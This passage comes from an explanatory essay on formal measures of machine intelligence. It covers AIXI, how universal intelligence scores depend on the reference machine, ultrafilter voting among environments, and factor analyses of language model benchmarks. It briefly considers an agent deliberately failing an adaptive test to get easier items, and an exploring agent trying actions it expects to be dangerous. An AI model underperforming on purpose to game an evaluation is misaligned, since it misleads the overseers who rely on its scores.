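The fullest account of the theory is the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use AIXI as the upper end of a continuum of intelligence. They place human-level AI lower down and, between the two, a superintelligence that can outperform large groups of human experts. They don't assign scores to these levels, and they say they don't mean their use of the measure literally.

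They also explain that AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with a language model's design and training method. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, the model might do better on a particular set of tasks, although AIXI would eventually do better as the set approached all computable tasks.

Some of the theory suggests that current methods could achieve a great deal. A large network trained to predict text from the internet can be seen as a limited version of the predictor inside AIXI, and software that searches and plans could supply the rest. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build one.

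## How the ranking depends on the reference machine

With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for the three environments, agent B beats agent A by 0.5875 to 0.525. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A wins by 0.69 to 0.62. A does better than B only in environment 1, so A leads whenever that environment has more than about 64% of the total weight.

A small change to the reference machine can reverse the order. On a machine where the shortest programs for the three environments have 1, 3 and 4 bits instead of 1, 2 and 3, A scores higher, 0.49 to 0.42. As in the Two Coins Game, the invariance theorem doesn't rule this out. If a new machine changes the length of each shortest program by at most 10 bits, an agent that scored 0.5 on the old machine is guaranteed a score of only about 0.0005 on the new one.

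*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that many measures of this type have a single environment, a mixture of all the others, in which every agent's expected reward equals its score. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing the environment in which all agents are tested.

### Prediction and action

The choice of machine matters less for prediction. Solomonoff induction, which AIXI extends, uses a universal prior to predict the next digit of a sequence. If a program can produce the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to this bound. The predictor sees every digit regardless of what it predicted, so the evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior.

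The constant can still be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a trained predictor's guarantee keeps the same form on another machine, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the translation. If complexities on the two machines differ by up to 10 bits, an environment's share of the total weight can differ by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

An agent, by contrast, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose AIXI has 100 presses of the red and blue buttons. Red always gives a reward of 0.3, while blue gives 0.5 in one environment and nothing in the other. Trying blue is worthwhile if the environment where it gives a reward has a probability above 1.5%. On a machine where that environment's program is 7 bits longer than the other's, its probability is only 0.8%, so AIXI presses red every time. It gets a total reward of 30, even if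 blue would have given 50, and never sees any evidence that its prior was misleading.

Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the rewards from its own policy but may never learn what rewards other actions would have produced. They construct two universal priors that exploit this weakness.

### The indifference prior

The *indifference prior* makes every policy equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. It comes from a machine whose programs all begin with a key of m bits. Before each action reaches the environment, the machine leaves it unchanged if the corresponding bit of the key is 0 and reverses it if the bit is 1.

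The table shows what reaches the environment when a thermostat acts twice, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off".

| Key | Thermostat chooses 1, 1 | Thermostat chooses 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 01 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 11 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Each pair of actions appears once in each column. All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive any pair, whatever the thermostat chooses. The percepts don't depend on its choices, so every policy has the same expected reward. The no-free-lunch theorems give this result for equal weights, but here it holds under a universal prior.

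The machine is still universal, because a key of all zeros lets it run any ordinary program unchanged. However, it has to be built for a particular lifetime, because if the agent lives longer than m steps, its later actions arrive unscrambled and its choices matter again.

### The dogmatic prior

The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow a policy that someone else chose, such as "always press red". Leike and Hutter start with any universal prior and its mixture of environments, then define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like this mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. After any other action, the hell environment gives no reward from then on.

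The new prior gives most of the weight to hell and a little to the original mixture. The proof that AIXI obeys has three steps:

1. While the agent follows the policy, hell and the original mixture predict the same percepts with the same probabilities. No observation can therefore change their relative weights. If the ratio is 100 to 1, hell keeps a probability of about 99%.
2. Any other action earns nothing in hell and at most the maximum value of 1 in the original mixture, so its expected value is below 0.01.
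3. If the chosen policy has an expected value above 0.01, following it is the best choice.

AIXI leaves the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it. For example, if AIXI earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly and the chosen policy gets only every third digit right, AIXI will still follow that policy and do worse than random guessing. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem, because later rewards don't affect its choice.

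This proof requires the original mixture to be one of the environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, removes this condition by giving each environment its own version of hell, which has much more weight than the original environment.

The result depends on environments where one mistake can be permanent. Leike and Hutter note that in a class of environments where an agent can always get back to every state, its policy approaches the best possible one if it also looks further and further ahead over time. This exception doesn't remove the problem, because the real world contains permanent mistakes.

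### Any computable policy can come near the top

These priors can drastically change universal intelligence scores. Suppose AIXI's first action on some machine is to press red. Another universal prior can give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where pressing red first leads to no reward forever and pressing blue first leads to the maximum reward forever. Under that prior, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with blue scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

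The dogmatic prior can also give a poor agent a high score. For any computable policy, some universal prior puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The policy could be to do nothing, as a rock does, or to play chess like Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter placed near the bottom of their ranking. Conversely, an AIXI built with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as possible on an ordinary reference machine. AIXI is therefore guaranteed first place only when the score uses the same prior as AIXI.

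*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual solution in algorithmic information theory, which is to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This works well for compression and prediction, but it provides very little basis for ranking agents, because every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one.

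### Short translations

Nobody would choose these machines by accident, and Leike and Hutter call both of them unnatural. But excluding them requires a rule for what counts as natural. One proposal is to require that short programs can translate between the chosen machine and an ordinary one. The table gives upper limits on the lengths of these programs, leaving out constant terms that depend on the ordinary machine.

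| Prior | Translator for running its machine on an ordinary one | Translator for running an ordinary machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Enough bits to describe the lifetime m | m bits |
| Dogmatic | Enough bits to describe the policy and the threshold | 7 bits for a threshold of 0.01 |

Requiring short translations in both directions works well against the scrambling machine, because Leike and Hutter's construction needs a translation of a million bits in one direction for a lifetime of a million steps. The requirement works much less well against the dogmatic prior, because "do nothing" and 0.01 both have short descriptions. A machine can therefore have short translations to and from an ordinary one and still make AIXI do nothing.

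Leike and Hutter raise a different objection, that the rule only moves the choice to the ordinary machine used for comparison. Two people who use different machines for that comparison may accept different reference machines under the same rule.

### Symmetry between reward and punishment

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), Alexander and Hutter propose a rule that doesn't require a comparison machine. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and pair each environment with a mirror image that swaps rewards and punishments. A machine is symmetric if both environments in every pair have the same complexity.

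Suppose an agent always presses red and earns 0.4 in some environment. In the mirror image it loses 0.4, and since the weights are equal, the two cancel. Any agent that ignores rewards therefore scores 0 on a symmetric machine, so "do nothing" can now come first only if no agent scores above 0. An agent that treats punishments as rewards, but is otherwise identical to another agent, gets the negative of that agent's score.

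Alexander and Hutter consider it reasonable for such an agent to have negative intelligence if the score measures performance. They consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure, because getting every answer wrong on a true-or-false test is as hard as getting every answer right. By that measure, an agent that expertly seeks punishment scores the same as one that expertly seeks reward.

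Symmetry does not pick out a single machine, because any universal machine can be made symmetric by starting each program with an extra bit that sets whether the rewards are reversed. With this bit, the scrambling machine would still give every policy the same score, but that score would be 0.

Alexander and Hutter suggest a similar rule for actions, under which relabelling the actions in an environment doesn't change its complexity. This rule would prevent agents from scoring higher just because they press blue first, since the same environment with red and blue swapped would have equal weight. The rule alone would still allow a reference machine under which every agent that ever changes its first choice scores low, because "stick to your first choice" means the same thing after the labels are swapped.

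They also suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. Like Goertzel's weights for particular settings, this choice would suit a known purpose, but the result would no longer measure general intelligence.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) tries to find natural weights for the machines themselves. It begins with an ordinary machine and a string of a million random bits. The string almost certainly has no short program on the ordinary machine, so the chance of producing it from random input is about 2^−1,000,000. Müller then designs a "bad" machine that prints the string when its input is 0 and runs the ordinary machine when its input starts with 1. The bad machine's chance of producing the string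 is at least one half.

The bad machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate the bad one. Müller hoped to use this difference to identify unnatural machines. He imagined a random walk in which a machine receives random bits and, after each bit, may start to behave like another universal machine. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, these shares could serve as weights, and machines that are hard to imitate would get little weight.

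No such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. Müller constructs an endless series of machines, which he compares to a computer virus, where each machine is likely to turn into the next. The probabilities are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Multiplying them shows that a walk that reaches the first machine has at least about a 29% chance of following the series for ever.

Some smaller sets of machines have stable shares, but there is no uniquely natural set. Renaming the outputs of every machine in a set in the same computable way gives another set that works just as well. Physicists face the same choice when they describe a box of gas, since they could list positions before velocities or the other way round. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail for this reason. His argument is persuasive against a purely mathematical choice of machine,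 but people can still have practical reasons to prefer one notation to another.

Averaging over reference machines still requires a choice, because the average is equivalent to using one particular machine, and the weights determine which one. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that giving every universal machine some weight produces the same class of priors as using single machines. For prediction, Young's method can correct the weights as more data arrives, and its average excess error falls to zero, but an agent may never collect the data needed for that correction.

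*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on a reference machine. They could still write programs in their favourite languages and use interpreters to run them on it. A shared machine would make scores comparable, just as a shared definition of the metre makes measurements comparable. But researchers would need to agree before they knew how their own agents would rank.

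### More exploration

An agent that explores more than AIXI can help where a different reference machine does not. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp. On any reference machine, its average shortfall from the best achievable value approaches zero over time.

This guarantee has serious drawbacks. BayesExp sometimes has to try actions that, by its own estimates, will probably be very damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because even the best policy available from there earns very little reward.

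Extra exploration doesn't make the scores independent of the reference machine. Universal intelligence counts rewards from the start, and in the red-and-blue environment above, the first press determines the agent's entire score, so exploring later can't change it.

### Bennett's objection

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that the problem is the idea of intelligent software itself. What a program does depends on the hardware or other interpreter that runs it, so a claim about the performance of the program alone has no definite meaning. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", by analogy with Descartes's separation of mind and body.

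Bennett makes related arguments in later papers. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) claims that without an interpreter, all behaviours are equally complex. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) calls Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's measure "highly subjective" for the same reason.

His objection is convincing for programs but less so for agents in Legg and Hutter's theory. Their agents are policies, and a policy specifies the behavior that results when an interpreter runs the agent's program. The reference machine affects the score through the weights of the environments. Those weights would still depend on the machine if every agent were a physical robot.

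Bennett proposes replacing simplicity with *weakness*. Among the rules that fit the examples so far, a learner should choose the one compatible with the most situations. Suppose a robot can describe a road only as wet, cold or dark, in any combination. "Wet" is compatible with four descriptions: wet; wet and cold; wet and dark; and all three. "Wet and cold" is compatible with only two, so if both rules fit the examples, the robot should choose "wet".

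Bennett cites proofs that this method learns from the fewest examples, assuming that all tasks are equally likely and the system has a fixed vocabulary. Both assumptions affect the result. For example, changing the vocabulary can change which of two rules is weaker. With the three words above, "wet" and "cold" are equally weak, since each is compatible with four descriptions. If the vocabulary also includes "dusty", which can't be true of a wet road, "cold" is compatible with six descriptions and "wet" still with four. If the extra word is "hot" instead, "wet" is compatible with six and "cold" with four.

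Bennett recognises that the vocabulary matters and suggests choosing one that allows the weakest correct rules. The theoretical limit is a vocabulary that can express every fact, but he accepts that no finite system could have one.

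## Ranking agents without weighting environments

Universal intelligence needs weights on environments to rank agents, and those weights depend on the choice of reference machine. One way to avoid weights is to rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment. Another is to treat environments as voters that decide which agent is better.

### Dominance

One agent *dominates* another if it earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. Dominance gives only a partial order, as in the Two Coins Game. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it.

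Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which seemed to be a point in its favour. Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, including a rock's policy of doing nothing. Suppose someone claims that a chess program dominates the rock. The proof refutes the claim in three steps:

1. Find a history in which both have acted alike so far but now act differently. For example, after seeing an opening position, the program moves a pawn and the rock does nothing.
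2. Build an environment that reproduces this history. If the agent then does what the rock does, it gets the maximum reward for ever. If it does anything else, it gets nothing from then on.
3. The rock earns more than the program in this environment, so the program does not dominate it.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". It is computable even if the policy it favours is not, because its program stores only one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many states, so limiting the comparison to finite-state environments would not help.

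The same method can build an environment that favours the chess program. Dominance therefore can't rank any two non-random policies that ever act differently. Excluding the buddy environments would restore some rankings, but that amounts to giving those environments a weight of zero.

### Environments as voters

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares two agents by an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. The size of the lead makes no difference, just as Elo chess ratings count only wins, losses and draws. Alexander defends ignoring the size of the lead by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that differs only in having rewards 10,000 times larger. He considers only deterministic agents and environments.

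A single environment of this kind would be a poor test of agents, because a second agent could earn the same reward as the first by repeating its list of actions and ignoring all percepts. The mixture environment that reproduces universal intelligence avoids this problem because its percepts are partly random, so one list of actions doesn't suit every run.

Using several environments and counting their votes creates a different problem. The table shows what three agents earn in three environments.

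| Environment | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

X beats Y in environments 1 and 3, Y beats Z in 1 and 2, and Z beats X in 2 and 3. Each agent loses to another by two votes to one, so the votes form a cycle and produce no ranking.

### Arrow's theorem and infinite electorates

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't avoid such problems without serious drawbacks. Suppose a rule turns any set of votes on three or more candidates into one ranking and meets two conditions. First, if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the rule ranks that candidate higher. Second, the final order of any two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow's theorem states that if there are finitely many voters, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences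 always decide the result. In an election between agents, the dictator would be a single environment.

With infinitely many voters, other rules become possible. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that these rules correspond to *ultrafilters*. An ultrafilter is a consistent choice of which sets of voters count as a majority. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with four rules:

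- A set with no voters is not a majority.
- Adding voters to a majority gives another majority.
- If a set is not a majority, the remaining voters are.
- The voters that two majorities have in common are also a majority.

The last rule prevents cycles, though it seems wrong for ordinary elections. In the example, X ranks above Y in environments 1 and 3, and Y ranks above Z in environments 1 and 2. Environment 1 is in both pairs, so it is the only one where X is certain to rank above Z. If both pairs count as majorities, environment 1 must count as a majority by itself.

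The rules always produce a dictator when there are three voters. Either voter 1 alone is a majority, or voters 2 and 3 together are. In the second case, either voter 2 alone is a majority, or voters 1 and 3 together are. If both pairs are majorities, then voter 3, who is in both, is a majority alone. The same reasoning works for any finite number of voters. *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* derives Arrow's theorem this way, from a 2013 proof that the groups able to control an election form an ultrafilter.

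An infinite electorate can have a *free* ultrafilter, in which no single voter is a majority. No finite group is a majority either, since by the argument above it would then contain a dictator. Every set that leaves out only finitely many voters is therefore a majority. For other sets, the four rules may not determine whether the set is a majority. For example, if X wins in every even-numbered environment and Y in every odd-numbered one, one of them must win the election, but the rules don't determine which.

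Arrow's theorem also assumes that voters can vote any way they like. An environment's votes in different elections are connected, because they all come from the rewards it gives. Alexander accepts that this might allow other voting rules, but expects the loophole to be hard to use.

### Teams and quitters

Given an ultrafilter and a list of environments, any two agents are either equally intelligent or one is more intelligent than the other. If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z. The agents therefore form a total order with ties, and adding another agent never changes the order of the others.

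Alexander also proves theorems about modifying and combining agents. In one, a team waits for its first observation, which is a number, and then acts as its first member if the number is even and as its second if it is odd. If A ranks above C and B ranks above D, the team of A and B ranks above the team of C and D. To see why, suppose the environments that start with an even number are a majority. They overlap with the majority in which A beats C, and the overlap is itself a majority. There the teams act as A and C, so the first team beats the second. The odd case works the same way with B and D.

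Weighted averages do not guarantee this. The table gives an example with two equally weighted environments.

| Agent or team | Even first observation | Odd first observation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Team of C and D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A and B are each much better on average than C and D, but their team does worse in both environments because it always uses the wrong member.

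By another theorem, a team of this sort always ties with one of its members, even if it uses a more elaborate rule to decide which member to follow. This is harder to accept as a fact about intelligence. Suppose every environment is a match of either chess or Go, and a team combines a chess specialist with a Go specialist. If the chess matches are a majority, the team ties with the chess specialist, although it plays chess equally well and Go far better. The team's versatility does not raise its rank, which is a serious fault in a measure of general intelligence. Alexander concedes that these comparisons may be too "monolithic" to capture real intelligence.

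Alexander also considers agents that quit, doing nothing more once their total reward reaches a target. If environments never punish agents and give no reward for doing nothing, an agent that quits can't rank above the same agent without the target. It can rank higher if environments punish agents, since stopping after earning 1 might avoid losing 3 later, but it might also miss a reward of 10. He concludes that which version is more intelligent should depend on how much risk we are willing to accept.

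### Mixtures of agents

A team can also use a lottery to choose which member acts. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, David Quarel, Len Du and Hutter study an agent that draws one member at random at the start and acts as that member throughout. In any environment, its expected reward is the average of the members' expected rewards, weighted by their chances of selection. Its universal intelligence is the average of the members' scores, with the same weights. An equal mixture of two agents that score 0.525 and 0.5875 therefore scores about 0.556, and no mixture can score higher than its best member.

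A policy in Legg and Hutter's theory has no private memory in which to store the result of the draw, so the mixture uses its past actions as evidence of that result. Suppose one member presses red 90% of the time, the other presses it 50% of the time, and each is equally likely to be selected. The mixture's first press is red with probability 0.7. If it is red, the first member becomes the more likely choice, and the probability of pressing red again rises to about 0.76.

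These mixtures lead to several results that hold whatever weights the environments have:

- **Randomness gives no advantage.** An agent that presses red with probability 0.6 in some situation scores the same as an equal mixture of two versions of itself, one with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.7. Its score is the average of theirs, so it can't be better than both.
- **Two kinds of symmetry are the same.** Mixing an agent equally with a version that treats rewards as punishments gives an agent that responds to both in the same way. If all such agents score 0, the two versions must have opposite scores.
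- **Some groups of agents can't be singled out.** An equal mixture of "always red" and "always blue" acts at random, but its reward is never below that of both members. No environment can therefore make every non-random agent do better than every random one.

Mixtures also show that allowing chance can affect comparisons between agents. Alexander and Pedersen compare four versions of the theory, in which agents, environments, both or neither may act at random. They look for ways to convert agents and environments from one version to another without changing which agent does better. If all rewards are whole numbers, no two versions allow such conversions in both directions. For example, mixing two random environments in different proportions can give an agent infinitely many expected rewards between 0 and 1, but no whole numbers between 0 and 1 can match them. Alexander and Pedersen don't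 know whether the result holds when rewards can be fractions.

### Choosing an ultrafilter

Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can construct one. The proof uses the axiom of choice, which allows one to pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) explains that the other standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove it. Any non-dictatorial voting rule that meets Arrow's conditions for an infinite electorate would provide a free ultrafilter, so nobody can construct such a rule either.

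Even if someone had a free ultrafilter, no practical test could show how it ranked two agents. If each environment has one vote, no finite set of environments can affect the ranking, and people will only ever build finitely many. Alexander criticises universal intelligence for depending almost entirely on environments with complexities of up to 100 bits. Under a free ultrafilter, those environments have no influence at all, because there are only finitely many of them too.

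Alexander defends using infinitely many environments by comparing them to the infinite tape of a Turing machine, which is also a useful simplification. But a Turing machine that halts uses only a finite part of its tape, so a real computer with enough memory can run the same computation. An election decided by a free ultrafilter has no such finite version, because with finitely many environments only dictatorships remain.

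Different ultrafilters also give different rankings. The rock does better than the chess program in infinitely many buddy environments, because these can differ in what the agent observes after its crucial action. The program does better in equally many. Any infinite set of environments on the list is a majority under some free ultrafilter, so if the list contains every computable environment without randomness, one ultrafilter ranks the program higher and another ranks the rock higher. The same applies to any two agents that act differently in one of these environments.

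Alexander sees this variety as an advantage, because different elections could measure different kinds of intelligence. For example, an election among environments that each pit the agent against a different chess program would compare how well agents play chess. He calls the ultrafilter a "master-parameter" that contains all the arbitrary decisions, such as how much to discount later rewards, so by his account the arbitrary choice has moved from the weights to the ultrafilter.

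Choosing an ultrafilter looks even more like choosing a reference machine in light of Kirman and Sondermann's "invisible dictators". *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) studies these dictators in electorates that form an infinite list. Mathematicians can extend such a list with ideal voters, one for each free ultrafilter, and one of these voters then dictates the result. Choosing an ultrafilter is like choosing one ideal environment to judge every agent, much as choosing a reference machine means choosing one mixture environment. But people can write down a reference machine and argue about whether it is biased, which they can't do with a free ultrafilter.

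## What happens when real systems are ranked

Nobody can test an agent in infinitely many environments, so any ranking of real systems must use a finite set of tests. Early researchers tried to sample their tests from the environments in the theory of universal intelligence. More recent rankings mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks for comparing AI systems.

### Random programs as tests

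Universal intelligence gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. In 2011, Legg and Veness got this effect without calculating weights. They generated programs by choosing each bit at random, which makes short programs more likely. They then ran an agent in each program's environment and averaged its rewards.

Their reference machine used an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. These move a pointer left or right along a tape, add or subtract 1 from the number at the pointer, read an input, write an output, and start or end a loop. The program reads the agent's action as its input. The first number it writes becomes the reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next becomes the observation. For example, a three-symbol program can read the action and write it twice. If the tape holds numbers from 0 to 4, the best policy in this environment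 is always to choose 4.

Because of the halting problem, Legg and Veness discarded the roughly 10% of programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that acting at random would score zero. Alexander and Hutter later proposed the same symmetry as a rule for reference machines.

With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

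1. **Random** chooses every action by chance.
2. **Freq** usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. **Q(0)** is a simple form of Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation.
4. **Q(λ)** also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward.
5. **HLQ(λ)** adjusts its own learning rate as well.
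6. **MC-AIXI** approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

All the scores fell when the agents had fewer cycles, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learned slowly. The other agents kept their order. Using tapes with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5 gave similar results, as did swapping the reward and the observation. Simulating more futures consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but looking further back into its history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8.

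Legg and Veness expected this order and took it as a sign that the test worked. They tried only one reference machine, with small changes. Their result is evidence that a simple machine, chosen without any special purpose, can rank learning algorithms sensibly. It is much weaker evidence about how the same agents would rank on a very different machine.

### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, identified several obstacles to turning universal intelligence into a test. Sampling environments by simplicity produces the same trivial ones again and again. They estimated that environments with complexities of up to 4 bits would have about 95% of the weight. Many environments are also useless for comparing agents because they give the same rewards whatever the agent does.

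They therefore required every environment to be *reward-sensitive*, meaning that the agent can always affect its future rewards, and *balanced*, meaning that acting at random earns zero on average. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, a program's length plus the logarithm of its longest response time. A 20-bit program that takes at most 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 30 on this measure.

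Their "anytime" test can stop at any moment and still give a score. It works like this:

1. Start with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of 1 microsecond.
2. Pick an environment at that level that the agent has not yet met, and let the agent act until the time runs out.
3. Record the agent's average reward, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. Change the complexity level by half that proportion. At level 10, a reward of 0.4 raises the level to 12, and a reward of −0.5 then lowers it to 9.
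5. Make the time limit 50% longer and return to step 2.

The score is the average of all recorded rewards. An agent could fail on purpose to get easier environments, but the bad rewards from failing would lower its score.

Starting at a microsecond lets the same test work for very fast programs and slow animals, but it also makes speed part of the score. A person who needs a second for each action cannot act in the first 35 rounds and scores zero in each. If the person then averages 0.5 per round, their score is 0.11 after 45 rounds, which take just under three minutes. After 55 rounds it is 0.18, but by then the test has lasted 2.7 hours. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts steps instead of time, which removes the advantage of speed.

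### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version of the test without the adaptive steps. Each environment had three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in repeating patterns and left rewards or punishments behind. The player could see everything but had to work out which character was which.

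Twenty people from a university department each completed seven environments, with 350 moves in total. A standard Q-learning program played the same environments. The people averaged 0.237 and the program averaged 0.259, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both tended to do worse on more complex patterns.

Some of the conditions favoured the program. The researchers had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of this type. They could also reset the program between environments, while people carried over their habits from one to the next.

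Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attributed the result mainly to the choice of environments, not to Q-learning being as intelligent as a person. Sampling by simplicity favours very simple patterns, and they thought this prevented rich interaction even in the more complex environments. They wanted to give more weight to environments that reward social skills and building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness similarly suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

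This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a prior judgement that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Legg and Veness also judged their test by whether it gave the order they expected. Checking a new test against clear cases is reasonable, like checking a thermometer in ice and boiling water. But if researchers change the environments whenever the order looks wrong, the test can't provide independent evidence for that order.

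Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggested a new discipline, "universal psychometrics", for comparing people, animals and machines on general tests. The group then developed another test in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012), and returned to the proposed discipline in *Universal psychometrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2014). Hernández-Orallo later moved away from a single score. His OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposes 14 abilities that a system might have independently of one another.

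### Do AI systems differ in one main way?

Researchers can also start from the scores of existing systems and look for a common pattern. If systems that do well on one test usually do well on the others, a single hidden variable, called a factor, may explain most of the differences between them. Psychologists have used this method, called factor analysis, to study human abilities for over a century.

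Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Three factors explained 82% of the variance in the models' scores. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). The factor model fitted the data poorly by standard measures, as they expected with so few language models, but a second statistical method also produced three factors.

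The table gives the model with the highest score on each factor. Zero is the average for the 29 models.

| Model | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command beta (52B) | **1.40** | −0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-NeoX | −0.33 | **1.22** | −0.30 |
| InstructGPT davinci-003 | 1.21 | 0.47 | **3.58** |

These scores give only a partial order, because InstructGPT ranks above GPT-NeoX in two columns and below it in the third. Training can also raise one factor while lowering another. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling.

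Other studies found a more dominant factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's "Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" (2024) analyzed about 100 public models using principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. Epoch AI's "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness" (2025) also found one dominant component. A second, weaker one distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics.

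*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. The paper calls this strong evidence of a general capability, but also a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

### Why a common factor is not an order of minds

A shared cause can produce a common factor even if the abilities are separate. Among children of different ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Model size could have the same effect as age. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, larger models tended to score higher on all three factors, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.70. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor models and observational scaling laws both wrongly treat size as a capability. It proposes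 a different model, which made better predictions than the scaling laws.

A factor also depends on which systems are in the sample. Suppose four language models and two specialised programs take a test of facts and a test of reasoning.

| System | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Language model 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Language model 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Language model 3 | 60 | 50 |
| Language model 4 | 80 | 70 |
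| Search engine | 80 | 10 |
| Logic program | 20 | 70 |

Among the four language models, the two scores rise together, so one component explains all of the variance and the models form a perfect ranking. When the other two systems are included, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.05. The best single component then explains only 53% of the variance, close to the 50% minimum possible with two tests, so the six systems don't differ mainly in one way.

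Language models resemble one another far more than possible minds do. Most use similar networks and learn from similar text, so a factor found among them is weak evidence about octopuses, companies or AIXI. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every system in the sample lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. If every model scored zero on that test, the test would add nothing to the variance, however important memory might be.

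### Measuring abilities separately

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) developed a method that evaluates AI systems without comparing them with one another. They point out that factor analysis works well for people because human populations are fairly stable, but the factors found for language models can change within months as new models are added.

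The method first rates questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds, using scales that start at 0 and have no upper limit. GPT-4o followed written guidelines for these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people agreed on.

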